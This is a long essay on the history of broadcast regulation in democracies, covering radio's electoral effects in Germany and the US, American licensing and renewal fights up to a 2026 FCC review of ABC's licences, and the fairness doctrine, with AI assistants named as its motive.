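# How Democracies Regulated Radio, Television and Cable, and What Carries Over to AI

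## What radio, television and cable changed, and how to judge the response

Broadcasting, which sends the same sound or pictures to a large public at once, reached households as radio in the 1920s, television in the 1950s and cable television from the 1970s. Each arrival was a broadcast shock, meaning that the medium spread fast and changed who could reach a mass audience before rules for it existed. Democratic governments responded with licences, fairness rules, public broadcasters, limits on ownership and duties to carry certain channels, and the press set up councils to judge complaints against itself. The record of these measures has a new use because AI assistants (systems that use a language model to answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web) now answer questions about news and politics for a very large public.

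### Three arrivals

Before radio, a politician could not speak to a million people in one evening. Newspapers reached that many, but in print, hours late and through an editor. Radio brought live speech into people's homes. KDKA in Pittsburgh, the first commercially licensed station in the United States, broadcast the returns of the 1920 presidential election when almost nobody owned a set. The country had five licensed stations in 1921 and 500 in 1924, according to APM Reports (2014). By the 1930 census, 12 million American homes, or 40.3 percent, had a radio (Census Bureau, *History and the Census*).

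Television spread even faster. Nine percent of American households had a set in 1950, 65 percent in 1955 and 93 percent in 1965. By 1960 the average viewer watched more than five hours a day, according to Macmillan's *Television Transforms Culture and Politics*, a textbook chapter. Dwight Eisenhower had already run the first televised presidential advertisements in 1952. A television channel takes up far more of the airwaves than a radio station, so each area had room for only a few channels, and very large audiences watched the same programmes on the same evening.

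Television lowered voter turnout in the United States, according to Gentzkow (2006), *Television and Voter Turnout*, which estimated the effect by comparing cities that got television in different years. The fall was large enough to explain between a quarter and a half of the whole decline in turnout since the 1950s. Gentzkow attributes it to people giving up newspapers and radio for television, which carried less politics. But later work by the economist Mathias Bühler compares districts with public and with private television and finds that turnout fell only in the public ones, so the programmes mattered as well as television itself.

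Cable split the American television audience by sending dozens of channels by wire to paying homes. At the height of network television, almost all American viewers watched ABC, CBS or NBC. *One Nation Under Television* (MacDonald, 1990) reports that the three networks held only two-thirds of the audience by the end of the 1980s. People bored by politics could now avoid it all evening, and people who loved it could find a channel that shared their opinions, which is how cable news also came to shift votes.

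### Why a hill can stand in for an experiment

None of this shows that broadcasts change minds. If regular listeners to a radio preacher say in a survey that they dislike the president, the preacher may have convinced them, or they may have disliked the president already and tuned in to hear someone agree. The survey can't show which, because people choose what they listen to.

Researchers can use terrain to separate the effect of broadcasts from listeners' tastes. Two similar towns may be equally far from a transmitter, with a ridge blocking most of the signal to one of them. If the towns voted alike before the broadcasts began and differently afterwards, listeners' tastes are a poor explanation, since nobody settled behind the ridge to escape a programme that did not yet exist. To make this comparison on a large scale, researchers use engineering software to calculate the signal each district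 should have received, based on the position, power and frequency of each transmitter, and then compare how the districts voted.

Engineers put transmitters near big cities, so raw signal strength partly measures closeness to a city, and big cities vote differently for reasons unrelated to radio. One remedy is to calculate the signal each place would receive if the earth were perfectly smooth, and hold that constant. The remaining differences in signal strength come from hills and valleys. Another remedy is to hold reception fixed and study what happens when the content changes.

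### Germany, 1928 to 1933

The content of German radio changed unusually sharply between 1929 and 1933. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the medium's early history into three phases. Until 1929 it carried concerts, lectures and weather, and from 1926 a regulation forbade political content. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, dropped that policy to fight a referendum that the Nazis and their allies had organised against war reparations. Ministers now spoke on air, the news leaned towards the government, and Nazis and Communists got almost no time. On January 30, 1933, Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five-week election campaign that followed. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in that campaign, compared with four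 in the whole previous decade.

The study covers about 950 districts and five parliamentary elections. Each election gets a number for the direction of the broadcasts: 0 in 1928, minus 1 from 1930 to 1932, and plus 1 in March 1933. The model multiplies this number by each district's radio exposure and estimates how well the product predicts the Nazi vote, after controlling for permanent differences between districts and changes that affected the whole country. If good reception were only a sign of a certain type of district, its link with the Nazi vote should not reverse when the direction of the broadcasts does.

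Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed between 1930 and 1933. In 1928, when programmes were apolitical, reception had no detectable link with the vote for the Nazis or any other party. In September 1930, each extra percentage point of predicted radio subscription was associated with 0.217 points less growth in the Nazi vote. At the average district's predicted subscription rate of 18.8 percent, that comes to 4.1 points, so without radio the party would have won about 22.3 percent instead of 18.2. In March 1933, radio accounted for 2.9 points of the party's 43.9 percent, roughly a quarter of its gain since November. The reversal appears whichever year's signal map the calculation uses, so new transmitters cannot explain it.

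The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone caused too little variation in reception, and Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from transmitters, with controls for nearby cities. The March 1933 election took place amid arrests and street violence, and if these were worse where reception was good, they account for part of the 2.9 points. Any estimate for a Germany with no radio is also an extrapolation, since even the worst-served district had some subscribers. These problems cast less doubt on the change in the direction of radio's effect than on either number.

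Radio also affected listeners differently. Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts raised the number of Jews deported, mostly after denunciations by neighbours, and the number of anti-Semitic letters to a party newspaper. The effect was strongest in towns with a history of pogroms going back to the fourteenth century. The broadcasts seem to have backfired where a sizeable Jewish community had lived without such hostility.

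### The radio priest and the 1936 election

In Germany, a fragile democracy, the state controlled radio, but the American case concerns a private citizen. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest, bought airtime on stations across the country and drew about 30 million listeners a week, as Wang (2021) recounts in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*. He admired Franklin Roosevelt at first but later turned against him. In the 1933 transcripts of his broadcasts, about two-thirds of his references to the president are favourable and none are hostile; in 1936, nearly 80 percent are hostile and none are favourable.

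For 1,978 counties outside the South, Wang computed the real signal of Coughlin's stations and controlled for the signal they would have had over smooth earth. Roosevelt's 1936 vote share, which averaged 57 percent, was 2.4 points lower in counties whose reception was one standard deviation better (a typical gap between counties). In a stricter comparison of neighbouring counties in the same state with nearly equal smooth-earth signals, the gap was 2.1 points for pairs whose real signals clearly differed. It was about 1.0 for pairs whose real signals differed only slightly. Adding the South to the main sample lowers the estimate to 1.4 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, so the evidence is stronger outside the South than for the country as a whole.

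The same study calculates a persuasion rate, the share of new listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt but did not because of the broadcasts. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised regular listening by 12.1 percentage points. In the model, 70.7 percent of voters would have backed Roosevelt had Coughlin been inaudible, so about 8.6 of every 100 people were new listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. He lost 2.4 of those 8.6, or 28 percent. That is higher than the 11.6 percent that Wang lists for Fox News and the 9.8 percent that Adena and colleagues calculate for Nazi radio in 1933, but lower than their 36.8 percent for the Weimar government's broadcasts against extremists in 1930. Persuading people not to vote for a candidate is easier than winning their votes, because those who stay home also count as persuaded.

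The 28 percent figure is rough. Its statistical margin runs from about 11 to 46 percent, and the listening data come from a 1938 poll that asked people to remember what they had listened to two years earlier.

Coughlin went on to defend Nazism on air, and cities with better reception became more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund. Wang explains in the American Economic Association's interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021) that this link appears only after his broadcasts turned openly anti-Semitic in the late 1930s. The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' own trade body, moved to end the programme in 1939, but his influence on voters outlasted it.

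The method works only if some places could not receive the programme, which limits its use for newer media. *Competing for Attention* (2022) studies a talk show carried mainly on AM radio, which travels so far that people almost everywhere in the continental United States could receive it. The paper therefore uses the number of rival programmes in each county instead. Studies of AI assistants face the same problem, because terrain does not block access to them.

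### The instruments and their capture

The oldest instrument is the licence, a time-limited state permission to broadcast on a frequency. The state can refuse, renew or withdraw a licence, and can attach two kinds of conditions to it. Content rules, such as a duty to air opposing views, concern what broadcasters say, and somebody has to listen and judge whether a station has complied. Structural rules concern who owns, carries or pays for a medium. An official can enforce a limit of one station per owner, for example, without listening to any programmes.

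Two other instruments are institutions, the public broadcaster and the press council. A public broadcaster has a public mission set by law, receives public funding, and by law is supposed to be independent of the government. A press council, usually set up by the press, judges complaints using a code of journalistic conduct and normally depends on the cooperation of the newspapers it judges.

Any of these can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the government or industry it was meant to be independent of. Weimar Germany shows how easily a government can do this. In the second half of 1932, a non-Nazi government centralised the regional radio companies under the Interior Ministry, and the minister ordered a daily "Government Hour" for official speeches. A few months later Hitler's ministers inherited a system that already answered to the government, and Joseph Goebbels wrote in his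 diary, "Radio and press are at our disposal." The Allies had this history in mind when they rebuilt German radio after 1945.

Industry capture is harder to notice than political control. A regulator that deals every week with the same few station owners, relies on them for information and perhaps hires from them may come to treat their prosperity as the public interest. It then refuses newcomers or writes rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This can happen without any change in the law, and voters may not notice it even at an election. Reducing political control can also make industry capture more likely, because moving a regulator further from ministers can leave it with nobody to talk to except the firms.

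### Four tests

Four questions can be put to any of these instruments:

1. Did it achieve its stated purpose?
2. Did it stay independent when power changed hands?
3. What did it cost in lawful speech?
4. Did it survive the next technology?

Weimar radio policy shows why a policy should be judged on more than whether it achieves its aim. The government wanted to hold back extremists, and by the estimate for 1930 its broadcasts did so modestly. Someone judging the policy on that alone in 1931 might have called it a success. But it gave control of radio to whoever controlled the government, which was a disaster. It also restricted speech, because legal parties with seats in parliament could not reach radio listeners.

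The loss of speech is the easiest harm to overlook, because it consists largely of programmes nobody made. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech for fear of a penalty or the cost of complying. The fairness doctrine, United States policy from 1949 to 1987, required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. A station that ran one contentious talk could therefore face demands for free airtime to answer it. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, argues that this made political argument bad business. Private bodies can also suppress lawful speech, as the trade association did when it moved against Coughlin, whose opinions were bigoted but lawful.

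The fourth question helps identify rules whose justification applies to only one technology. Governments often defended broadcast regulation on the grounds that there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted them. This argument, known as spectrum scarcity, is much weaker for a cable with dozens of channels.

The effect of a regulation on broadcasts is hard to isolate, because we can't observe the same country without the rule. American television in the 1960s was politically mild, perhaps because of the fairness doctrine, or perhaps because each of the three networks wanted to avoid offending anyone. Signal maps help measure how broadcasts affected voters, but they are not much use for measuring how regulation affected broadcasts. Comparing countries helps a little, but a country that adopts a strong public broadcaster usually differs from its neighbours in other ways too.

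The end of a rule on a known date is the nearest thing to an experiment. Political talk radio grew quickly in the United States after the repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1987, and Pienkny uses that break to estimate its effects. But satellites had just made it cheap to send one host's show to hundreds of stations, so some of the growth might have happened even with the doctrine still in force.

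## Licensing: deciding who may broadcast

American stations obeyed the fairness doctrine because they needed licences. A newspaper could ignore a federal demand for balance, but a station that did so might have to explain itself when its licence came up for renewal. Congress had begun with the narrower problem of stations interfering with each other's signals.

### The Zenith ruling

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 mainly for ships and amateur telegraphers. The act required the Secretary of Commerce to license anyone who applied. Herbert Hoover, who became secretary in 1921, nevertheless assigned each broadcaster a frequency and operating hours, and most complied because they benefited.

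Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover had given the Zenith Radio Corporation's Chicago station two hours a week, on Thursday nights, on a frequency it shared with a Denver station. Zenith moved to a better frequency that the United States had left to Canada, and the government took the company to court. In April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the Radio Act of 1912 gave the secretary no power to hold a station to a frequency or a timetable. The Justice Department came to the same view in July, and Hoover stopped trying to enforce either. Over the next seven months about 200 new stations went on the air, while older ones changed frequency or raised their power as they liked.

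Two stations on the same frequency can ruin the signal for everybody, so somebody had to decide who could use which frequency. At night AM signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of miles, so a listener between two cities with stations on the same frequency might hear only a whistle.

### The Radio Act and the two general orders

Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission (FRC), which became the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1934. Nobody could own a frequency. Stations held licences for at most three years, and the commission was to grant or renew a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress did not define this public-interest standard. Section 29 of the act forbade the commission to censor. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko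 2020), an essay against applying the standard to the internet, points out that a commission that prefers one applicant's programmes to another's is already judging speech.

The commission first tried to reduce the number of stations. In May 1928 it issued General Order 32, which required 164 of them to prove at a hearing that they served the public interest. More than 60 lost their licences or gave up.

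General Order 40 rearranged the whole band in August 1928. The commission reserved 40 of the 96 channels for "clear-channel" stations, each of which would be the only station in the country on its frequency at night. Most other stations had to share the remaining channels by splitting the day, lowering their power or signing off at sunset. Congress complicated the job by requiring that five geographic zones get equal shares, whatever their population.

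The new arrangement was a technical success. Farmers far from any city could now pick up a strong station at night, which they often couldn't do in 1926.

Licensing also settled who would dominate American radio. Samples and Matzko describe a commission that favoured well-funded affiliates of the new national networks and preferred a few powerful stations to many local ones. College stations did badly. The historian Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), counts 95 of them in 1927 and fewer than half as many in 1930. The commission seldom had to close one outright, because it could give a college daytime hours on a shared channel, and a commercial rival could then apply for those hours. Early licences ran for only a few months, so a college might have to defend itself in Washington repeatedly, with lawyers and engineers it could not afford.

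The commission explained these preferences in a 1929 decision about several Chicago stations, writing that there was "not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought" to have its own station. It would therefore favour stations that offered something to everyone, and it treated those that existed to promote one outlook as "propaganda" stations. This is a reasonable aim if channels really are few. But the commission did not count a union-owned station as serving everyone, even though it counted one that sold time to soap companies.

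Two stations with that label survived. WCFL belonged to the Chicago Federation of Labor, and WEVD, named after the late Socialist leader Eugene V. Debs, belonged to the Socialist Party. The commission put WCFL on a frequency where it had to go silent at night to avoid interfering with a station in Seattle, so it lost the hours when working people were at home. WEVD had to defend its licence, and kept it after the philosopher John Dewey and the publisher Oswald Villard spoke up for it. Samples and Matzko credit national pressure campaigns for both stations' survival, which suggests that a small radical station without well-known supporters would have fared worse.

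The political content of an applicant's programmes could also help it win a licence. In 1933 the commission took the frequency of two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, and gave it to WJKS in Gary, Indiana, partly to spread stations more evenly across the country and partly because WJKS broadcast programmes for immigrants that stressed loyalty to the nation and taught "American ideals".

### Renewal: the goat-gland doctor and the preacher

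Once the band was full, the commission's power lay mostly in deciding whether to renew licenses. It could only guess what a new applicant would broadcast, but at renewal it could judge a station by its record.

John Brinkley used KFKB, his station in Kansas, to sell patent medicines and to promote an operation that implanted goat glands in men's testicles as a cure for infertility. He also diagnosed listeners from their letters and prescribed his own remedies on air. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930, and everyone involved agreed that the reason was the content of his programmes. Brinkley argued that this was censorship, which Section 29 prohibited. The Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia rejected his argument in 1931 because it took censorship to mean stopping a broadcast in advance, whereas the commission had only looked at past conduct.

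Refusing Brinkley a licence probably spared some patients, though he went on to broadcast to Americans from a powerful station in Mexico. But the court's reasoning applied equally to stations that had harmed nobody's health. Four months later, in 1931, the Supreme Court held in *Near v. Minnesota* that a state could not shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed. Broadcasters could still be refused a licence because of what they had already aired.

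This difference soon mattered for Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles. His church's station, KGEF, ranked fourth among the city's 20 stations in a popularity poll and reached about 600,000 regular listeners. He used it to attack corruption, the Catholic Church and any judge he considered soft on crime. His broadcasts about a huge oil-stock fraud helped force out the district attorney, who was later convicted of taking a bribe. The city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, also resigned, and Mayor George Cryer decided not to run again. Cryer sued Shuler for defamation and lost before a jury.

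When KGEF's license came up for renewal, Shuler's enemies had a second chance. A restaurant supplier filed the complaint, and Nix volunteered to act as his lawyer. The commission normally held hearings in Washington and had its own examiner question the witnesses. This time it held the hearing in Los Angeles and let Nix run the case against Shuler, who had ended Nix's career. Shuler had to prove that his sermons served the public, whereas in a defamation suit Nix's side would have had to prove its claims.

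The examiner recommended renewal anyway. He thought Shuler "extremely indiscreet", but Shuler spoke for only three hours a week, and the station gave another 20 hours, mostly free of charge, to groups such as the Boy Scouts. The full commission overruled him, partly because Shuler had convictions for contempt of court, had offended Catholics and had caused "political distrust and civic discord". The appeals court upheld the decision in 1932, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

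Samples and Matzko chose this case because it supports their argument, and a summary of Shuler's anti-corruption work makes him look better than he was. He was a bigot who slandered people on the basis of rumour. But American law already had a remedy for slander, and Cryer had tried it. The renewal hearing let officials whom Shuler had embarrassed take his station without winning a slander case.

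### WLBT and the listeners

The best case for licensing comes from Jackson, Mississippi. WLBT, an NBC affiliate owned by a life insurance company, went on the air there in 1953. About 45 percent of the people in its main coverage area were black. In 1955 viewers complained that the station had cut off the civil rights lawyer Thurgood Marshall during a network programme and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". In 1957 it broadcast a programme in favour of segregation and refused time to opponents. The FCC kept renewing the licence despite years of complaints.

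In 1964 Everett Parker, who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, organised a challenge to the station's licence renewal. He knew viewers' recollections would not be enough, so volunteers in Jackson secretly recorded and logged a week of its broadcasts. His office and two black Mississippians, the civil rights leader Aaron Henry and the minister Robert L. T. Smith, then petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal.

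In 1965 the FCC rejected the petition without a hearing. It acknowledged that the complaints were serious and renewed WLBT's license for one year instead of the usual three, on condition that the station stop discriminating. But it held that the petitioners had no standing (the legal right to take part). At the time, only those with an economic stake or whose signal suffered interference could formally oppose a renewal. In practice, this meant that other broadcasters could object but the viewers and listeners whom the public-interest standard was meant to protect could not.

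The federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision in March 1966 and ordered a hearing. Warren Burger, later chief justice of the United States, wrote for the court that responsible representatives of the listening public could intervene, since the commission couldn't monitor thousands of stations by itself.

At the FCC's hearing in 1967, the examiner treated the church's witnesses as opponents who had to prove everything, and the commission then renewed WLBT's licence for a full three years. The case went back to Burger, who in June 1969 found the FCC's conduct "beyond repair", threw out the renewal and told the commission to invite new applicants. In 1971 a nonprofit group with black and white directors took over the station while the FCC chose a permanent owner, which took the rest of the decade. In 1972 the group hired William Dilday, one of the first black general managers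 of an American commercial television station.

In Mississippi in 1964, only a rule that let someone examine what the station broadcast could have done this. Viewers could hardly switch to a better station because Jackson had so few, and advertisers had little reason to side with black viewers. An ownership limit would not have affected a company with one station.

But the WLBT case is a stronger argument for listeners and courts than for the regulator. The FCC sided with WLBT every time it had to decide. Sixteen years passed between the cable-trouble sign and the change of operator, and the challengers needed a national church to pay for the fight. WLBT had shut out nearly half of its own audience, a fault that was unusually easy to describe without reference to anyone's opinions. A rule against that kind of discrimination would have caught WLBT and left Shuler on the air, whereas the public-interest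 standard caught them both.

Parker won the right to object for everyone, including people with very different aims. In 2023 an advocacy group, the Media and Democracy Project, petitioned against renewing the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station, mainly because of Fox News's false claims about voting machines. FCC staff dismissed the petition, and in October 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the agency to respond to the group's request for a decision by the full commission, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*. Conservative groups have used the same procedure against ABC.

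### Is spectrum really scarce?

All of these cases assume that government may judge a broadcaster's programmes, though it could not judge a newspaper's. The usual justification is that spectrum is scarce, so the state has to choose who gets a frequency, and those it chooses hold a public resource in trust for everyone else. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1943 and relied on it again in *Red Lion* (1969), which upheld the fairness doctrine.

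The economist Ronald Coase's 1959 article *The Federal Communications Commission* attacked the argument that scarce frequencies required licensing. People also want more land, steel and skilled labour than exists, he argued, yet no commission hands out steel to the manufacturers who best serve the public. Prices determine who gets it. The government was giving frequencies away, and when something valuable is free, more people want it than can have it. If a city gave away shop sites in its centre, it would soon need a commission to choose among the applicants, and some people would blame an unusual shortage of sites rather than the lack of a price.

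On this view, interference is a boundary problem. Two farmers cannot both plant the same field, so the law determines who owns it. Coase proposed defining rights to use a frequency at a certain place and power, selling them, and letting courts handle trespass. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. The FCC began auctioning frequencies for mobile services in 1994.

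Another economist, Thomas Hazlett, disputes the familiar story that chaos forced Congress to act in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990). In November 1926 an Illinois court ordered a station that had moved too close to the *Chicago Tribune*'s frequency to move away, because the *Tribune* had been there first. Judges were starting to do what Coase later recommended. Within weeks, Congress responded by making broadcasters sign away any claim to own their frequencies. Hazlett thinks the bargain gave established stations protection from newcomers and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium. He also notes that the commission decided against opening more of the spectrum to broadcasting, so it created some of the scarcity itself.

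Coase's argument seems logically right. The scarcity of frequencies explains why somebody must keep a register of them, but not why the registrar should consider what stations broadcast. Hazlett's history is less certain, because one local court order is weak evidence that judges could have settled the disputes among more than 700 stations before listeners gave up on radio.

An auction in 1928 might have produced much the same list of winners, since the networks would probably have outbid most colleges and unions. But a union that did buy a frequency could not later have lost it for being a "propaganda" station.

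Defenders of licensing have a second argument, which doesn't depend on scarcity. The public gave broadcasters something valuable for free, so it may ask for something in return. This is a fair point about the first holders of a licence, but it's weaker for a company that later bought its stations at a market price, as Disney did when it acquired ABC in 1996, because the seller has already received the value of the gift.

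### The early review of ABC's licences

When Disney bought ABC, it acquired several of the television stations now at the centre of the most serious American licensing dispute in decades. ABC owns eight stations, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. On April 28, 2026, the FCC told Disney to apply within 30 days to renew all eight licences. Television licences last eight years, and none of these was due for renewal before 2028.

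The head of the FCC's video division signed the three-paragraph order, *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026). It rests on a rule that lets the FCC demand an early application when one is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". The FCC had been investigating since 2025 whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated illegally in hiring and promotion. According to the order, an early review would also let the agency check whether the stations were meeting their public-interest obligations "more broadly".

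The agency had rarely used this power in half a century. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which opposed the review, notes that the FCC had never used it on all of a national network's own stations at once. The Philadelphia licence had 5.2 years left, and the Durham licence, the closest to expiry, had 2.5.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, defends the review by saying that broadcasters have a duty to operate in the public interest. The FCC (2026) made the legal argument in a notice the following month, which quoted a 1978 Supreme Court passage on "the physical scarcity of broadcast frequencies" and described broadcasters as "trustees of the nation's airwaves". It cited a 1983 ruling for the idea that a licence is a public trust, in another case brought by the United Church of Christ, the church that had challenged WLBT. The notice also sets out the statutory test for renewal,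 which requires the FCC to renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and shown no pattern of smaller ones.

This is a respectable reading of the law. Congress made public service a condition of the licence, and courts have upheld that condition for decades. A broadcaster that discriminated in hiring would be a legitimate target, but the dispute is over whether that was the real reason.

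Disney and ABC sued on August 18. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a campaign against the company's programmes. It is one side's account but quotes mostly public statements. In September 2025 Carr responded to remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel by telling broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." The renewal order came one day after President Donald Trump objected to another Kimmel joke. By August 2026 Disney had handed over more than 13,000 pages of documents.

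ABC also points to a change at the agency in January 2025. Four days before Trump took office, FCC staff dismissed four complaints about news coverage: three against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, and the petition described above, against a Fox station. Carr became chairman on January 20, and two days later the agency revived the complaints involving ABC, CBS and NBC, the networks Trump likes least, but not the one against the Fox station. This was close to a direct test of whether licensing stays independent when power changes hands, and the agency did badly on it.

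The government argued that the suit was premature because the FCC had not denied any renewal. It said an injunction would "only hobble" the agency's inquiry into discrimination, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. At a hearing in October, ABC's lawyer replied that waiting for the decision was like sitting with one's "head on a guillotine", as CBS News reported in *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*.

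Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington ruled for ABC on November 25 (CBS News, *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*). She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the review was retaliation for protected speech, and wrote that it was "not a close case". NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) gives the fullest account of her reasoning. She counted eleven times over two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and concluded that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also noted that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation, which makes it hard to see why early renewals were essential to it. On the claim that ABC had sued too soon, she held that a premature review could itself break the law if its purpose was to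 punish.

This is a preliminary injunction, so it stops the review while the case continues and does not finally decide who is right. It is also narrower than ABC wanted. ABC had asked the judge to bar the FCC from "any actions, formal or informal" to pressure the network over its programmes, but she refused because ABC had not specified what those future threats might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, Associated Press). Carr told reporters that the FCC would appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*), but by December 5 there was no public report that it had done so.

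### Leverage without revocation

ABC told the court that the threat had already changed what it broadcast, even though the FCC has never denied a renewal to any of its stations, which have held licences for up to 78 years. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television. *The View*, a daytime talk show already under a separate FCC inquiry over equal time for candidates, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the election. When Trump gave a prime-time address in July, ABC kept it off the network but streamed it online, which it says it would not otherwise have done. ABC had a reason to emphasise these decisions in court, but they are specific and some viewers would have noticed them.

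A rare penalty can deter lawful speech if it is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a station is worth $500 million and its owner thinks a certain interview raises the chance of losing the licence by one in a thousand. The expected loss is $500,000, which is probably more than the interview would earn. An owner who makes that calculation every week will drop a lot of lawful speech without the FCC asking. AliKhan reasoned similarly when she called the possible penalty "existential" and found it enough to deter a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness".

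The vagueness of the standard makes this worse, because a station can't know whether it has complied, so it can't be sure its licence is safe. An engineer can check that a station is within its frequency and power limits, but nobody can confirm that a talk show serves the public interest. Congress has lengthened licence terms from three years to eight, which should help, but the early-renewal rule lets the FCC reconsider a licence before its term ends whenever it is conducting an investigation.

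A full hearing can also take years. The licences stay in force meanwhile, which partly protects the owner, but the owner pays lawyers throughout and has to consider the pending decision in every editorial choice. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said of the revived complaint against ABC's Philadelphia station that "the process is the punishment". The complaint was still open when ABC sued, almost two years after the agency's own staff had dismissed it.

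Licensing brought order to the dial within about two years of the 1927 act. That required a register of frequencies and someone to enforce it. The power over programmes came from adding a renewal date and an undefined standard, the public interest. Both a church fighting segregation and politicians with a grudge have used that power. AliKhan's injunction does not change the standard. The Durham station's licence expires on December 1, 2028, about seven weeks before the end of Trump's term, and the FCC will then have to decide, as at any renewal, whether the station has served the public interest.

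## The fairness doctrine: duties, enforcement, repeal and effects

Between 1941 and 1987 the FCC tried to settle what the public-interest standard meant for political argument on the air. It began by banning broadcasters from airing their own editorials. In 1939 the licence of WAAB came up for renewal. WAAB was a Massachusetts station in the Yankee Network, which often aired attacks on Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Mayflower Broadcasting, whose owner was a disgruntled former Yankee employee, applied for the same licence. The FCC threatened to grant the application, but relented when Yankee promised to stop broadcasting editorials. On January 16, 1941 the commission wrote that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate".

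Samples and Matzko point out that the Mayflower decision suited Roosevelt, since Yankee was a critic of his. It also made station owners wary of all editorials, including radical ones, an effect the reformers at the FCC had not wanted. In 1948 the commission heard 49 witnesses in eight days of hearings. According to *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine* (Pickard 2018), a history sympathetic to the reformers, most progressive groups asked it to keep the ban on editorials. A spokesman for the CIO, a union federation, predicted that nearly all radio editorials would express the views of large corporations. The president of the National Association of Broadcasters replied that the First Amendment forbade the government to interfere.

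### The two duties

The FCC gave each side part of what it wanted. In the FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, the report of June 1, 1949 that founded the fairness doctrine, the commission let owners broadcast their opinions again but attached duties to all political programming. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine*, a legal history written for Congress in 2011, sets out the two duties in their standard form:

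1. A station had to devote "a reasonable portion of broadcast time" to discussing "controversial issues of public importance".
2. In doing so it had to be fair, which meant that it had to "affirmatively endeavor" to make its facilities available for "contrasting viewpoints held by responsible elements" on the issues it presented.

Unlike the equal-time rule for rival candidates, the doctrine covered far more than elections. The FCC applied it to proposals for pay television and to a nutritionist's advice on diet.

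"Affirmatively" meant that a station had to look for suitable speakers rather than wait for someone to object, and had to pay for them if no sponsor would. The FCC declined to make stations line up every side before a broadcast, because an opponent could then veto a programme by refusing to appear. It also declined to say how much balance was enough. It wrote that there could be no "all embracing formula", so each owner would have to use good judgement about subjects, formats and spokesmen. To show that it had the power to impose these duties, the FCC cited the court rulings against Brinkley, the goat-gland doctor, and Shuler, the preacher.

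Frieda Hennock, the first woman on the commission, dissented. She thought the FCC had no way to enforce fairness, so a ban on editorials was the only tool it had.

### A complaint, from Pennsylvania to the Supreme Court

Enforcement depended on complaints. A listener who thought a programme one-sided would normally ask the station for time to reply, and could write to the FCC if the station refused. The commission dismissed most complaints without contacting the station. When it did ask the station to respond, it checked whether the owner had acted "reasonably and in good faith" and did not judge whose opinion was right. If it found a violation, it usually ordered the station to broadcast more of the neglected side, though the heaviest penalty was loss of the licence.

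The FCC set a stricter procedure for attacks on individuals. Under the personal attack rule, which it wrote into its regulations in 1967, a station that broadcast an attack on someone involved in a public issue had a week to notify that person, send a script or tape, and offer time to reply. A companion rule covered stations that endorsed a candidate.

The case that tested these rules began in 1964 with a 15-minute talk on WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. The speaker, Billy James Hargis, was an anti-communist preacher who bought time on stations around the country. He talked about Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican candidate for president. Hargis told listeners that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges against city officials and had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. When Cook asked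 for time to reply, the station's owner offered to sell it to him at the rate Hargis had paid. Cook wanted it free and complained to the FCC, which sided with him.

The owner refused to obey and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a separate case, another appeals court struck down the 1967 regulations for violating free speech. The Supreme Court took the two cases together and unanimously upheld the FCC in both in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Most famously, it argued that the state could put listeners' rights ahead of broadcasters' because frequencies were scarce. The broadcasters had also warned that stations would avoid controversy altogether if covering it meant giving away airtime. The justices called that danger "at best speculative", because the FCC had told them it wasn't happening, but added that they could reconsider if experience showed otherwise.

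### What balance cost

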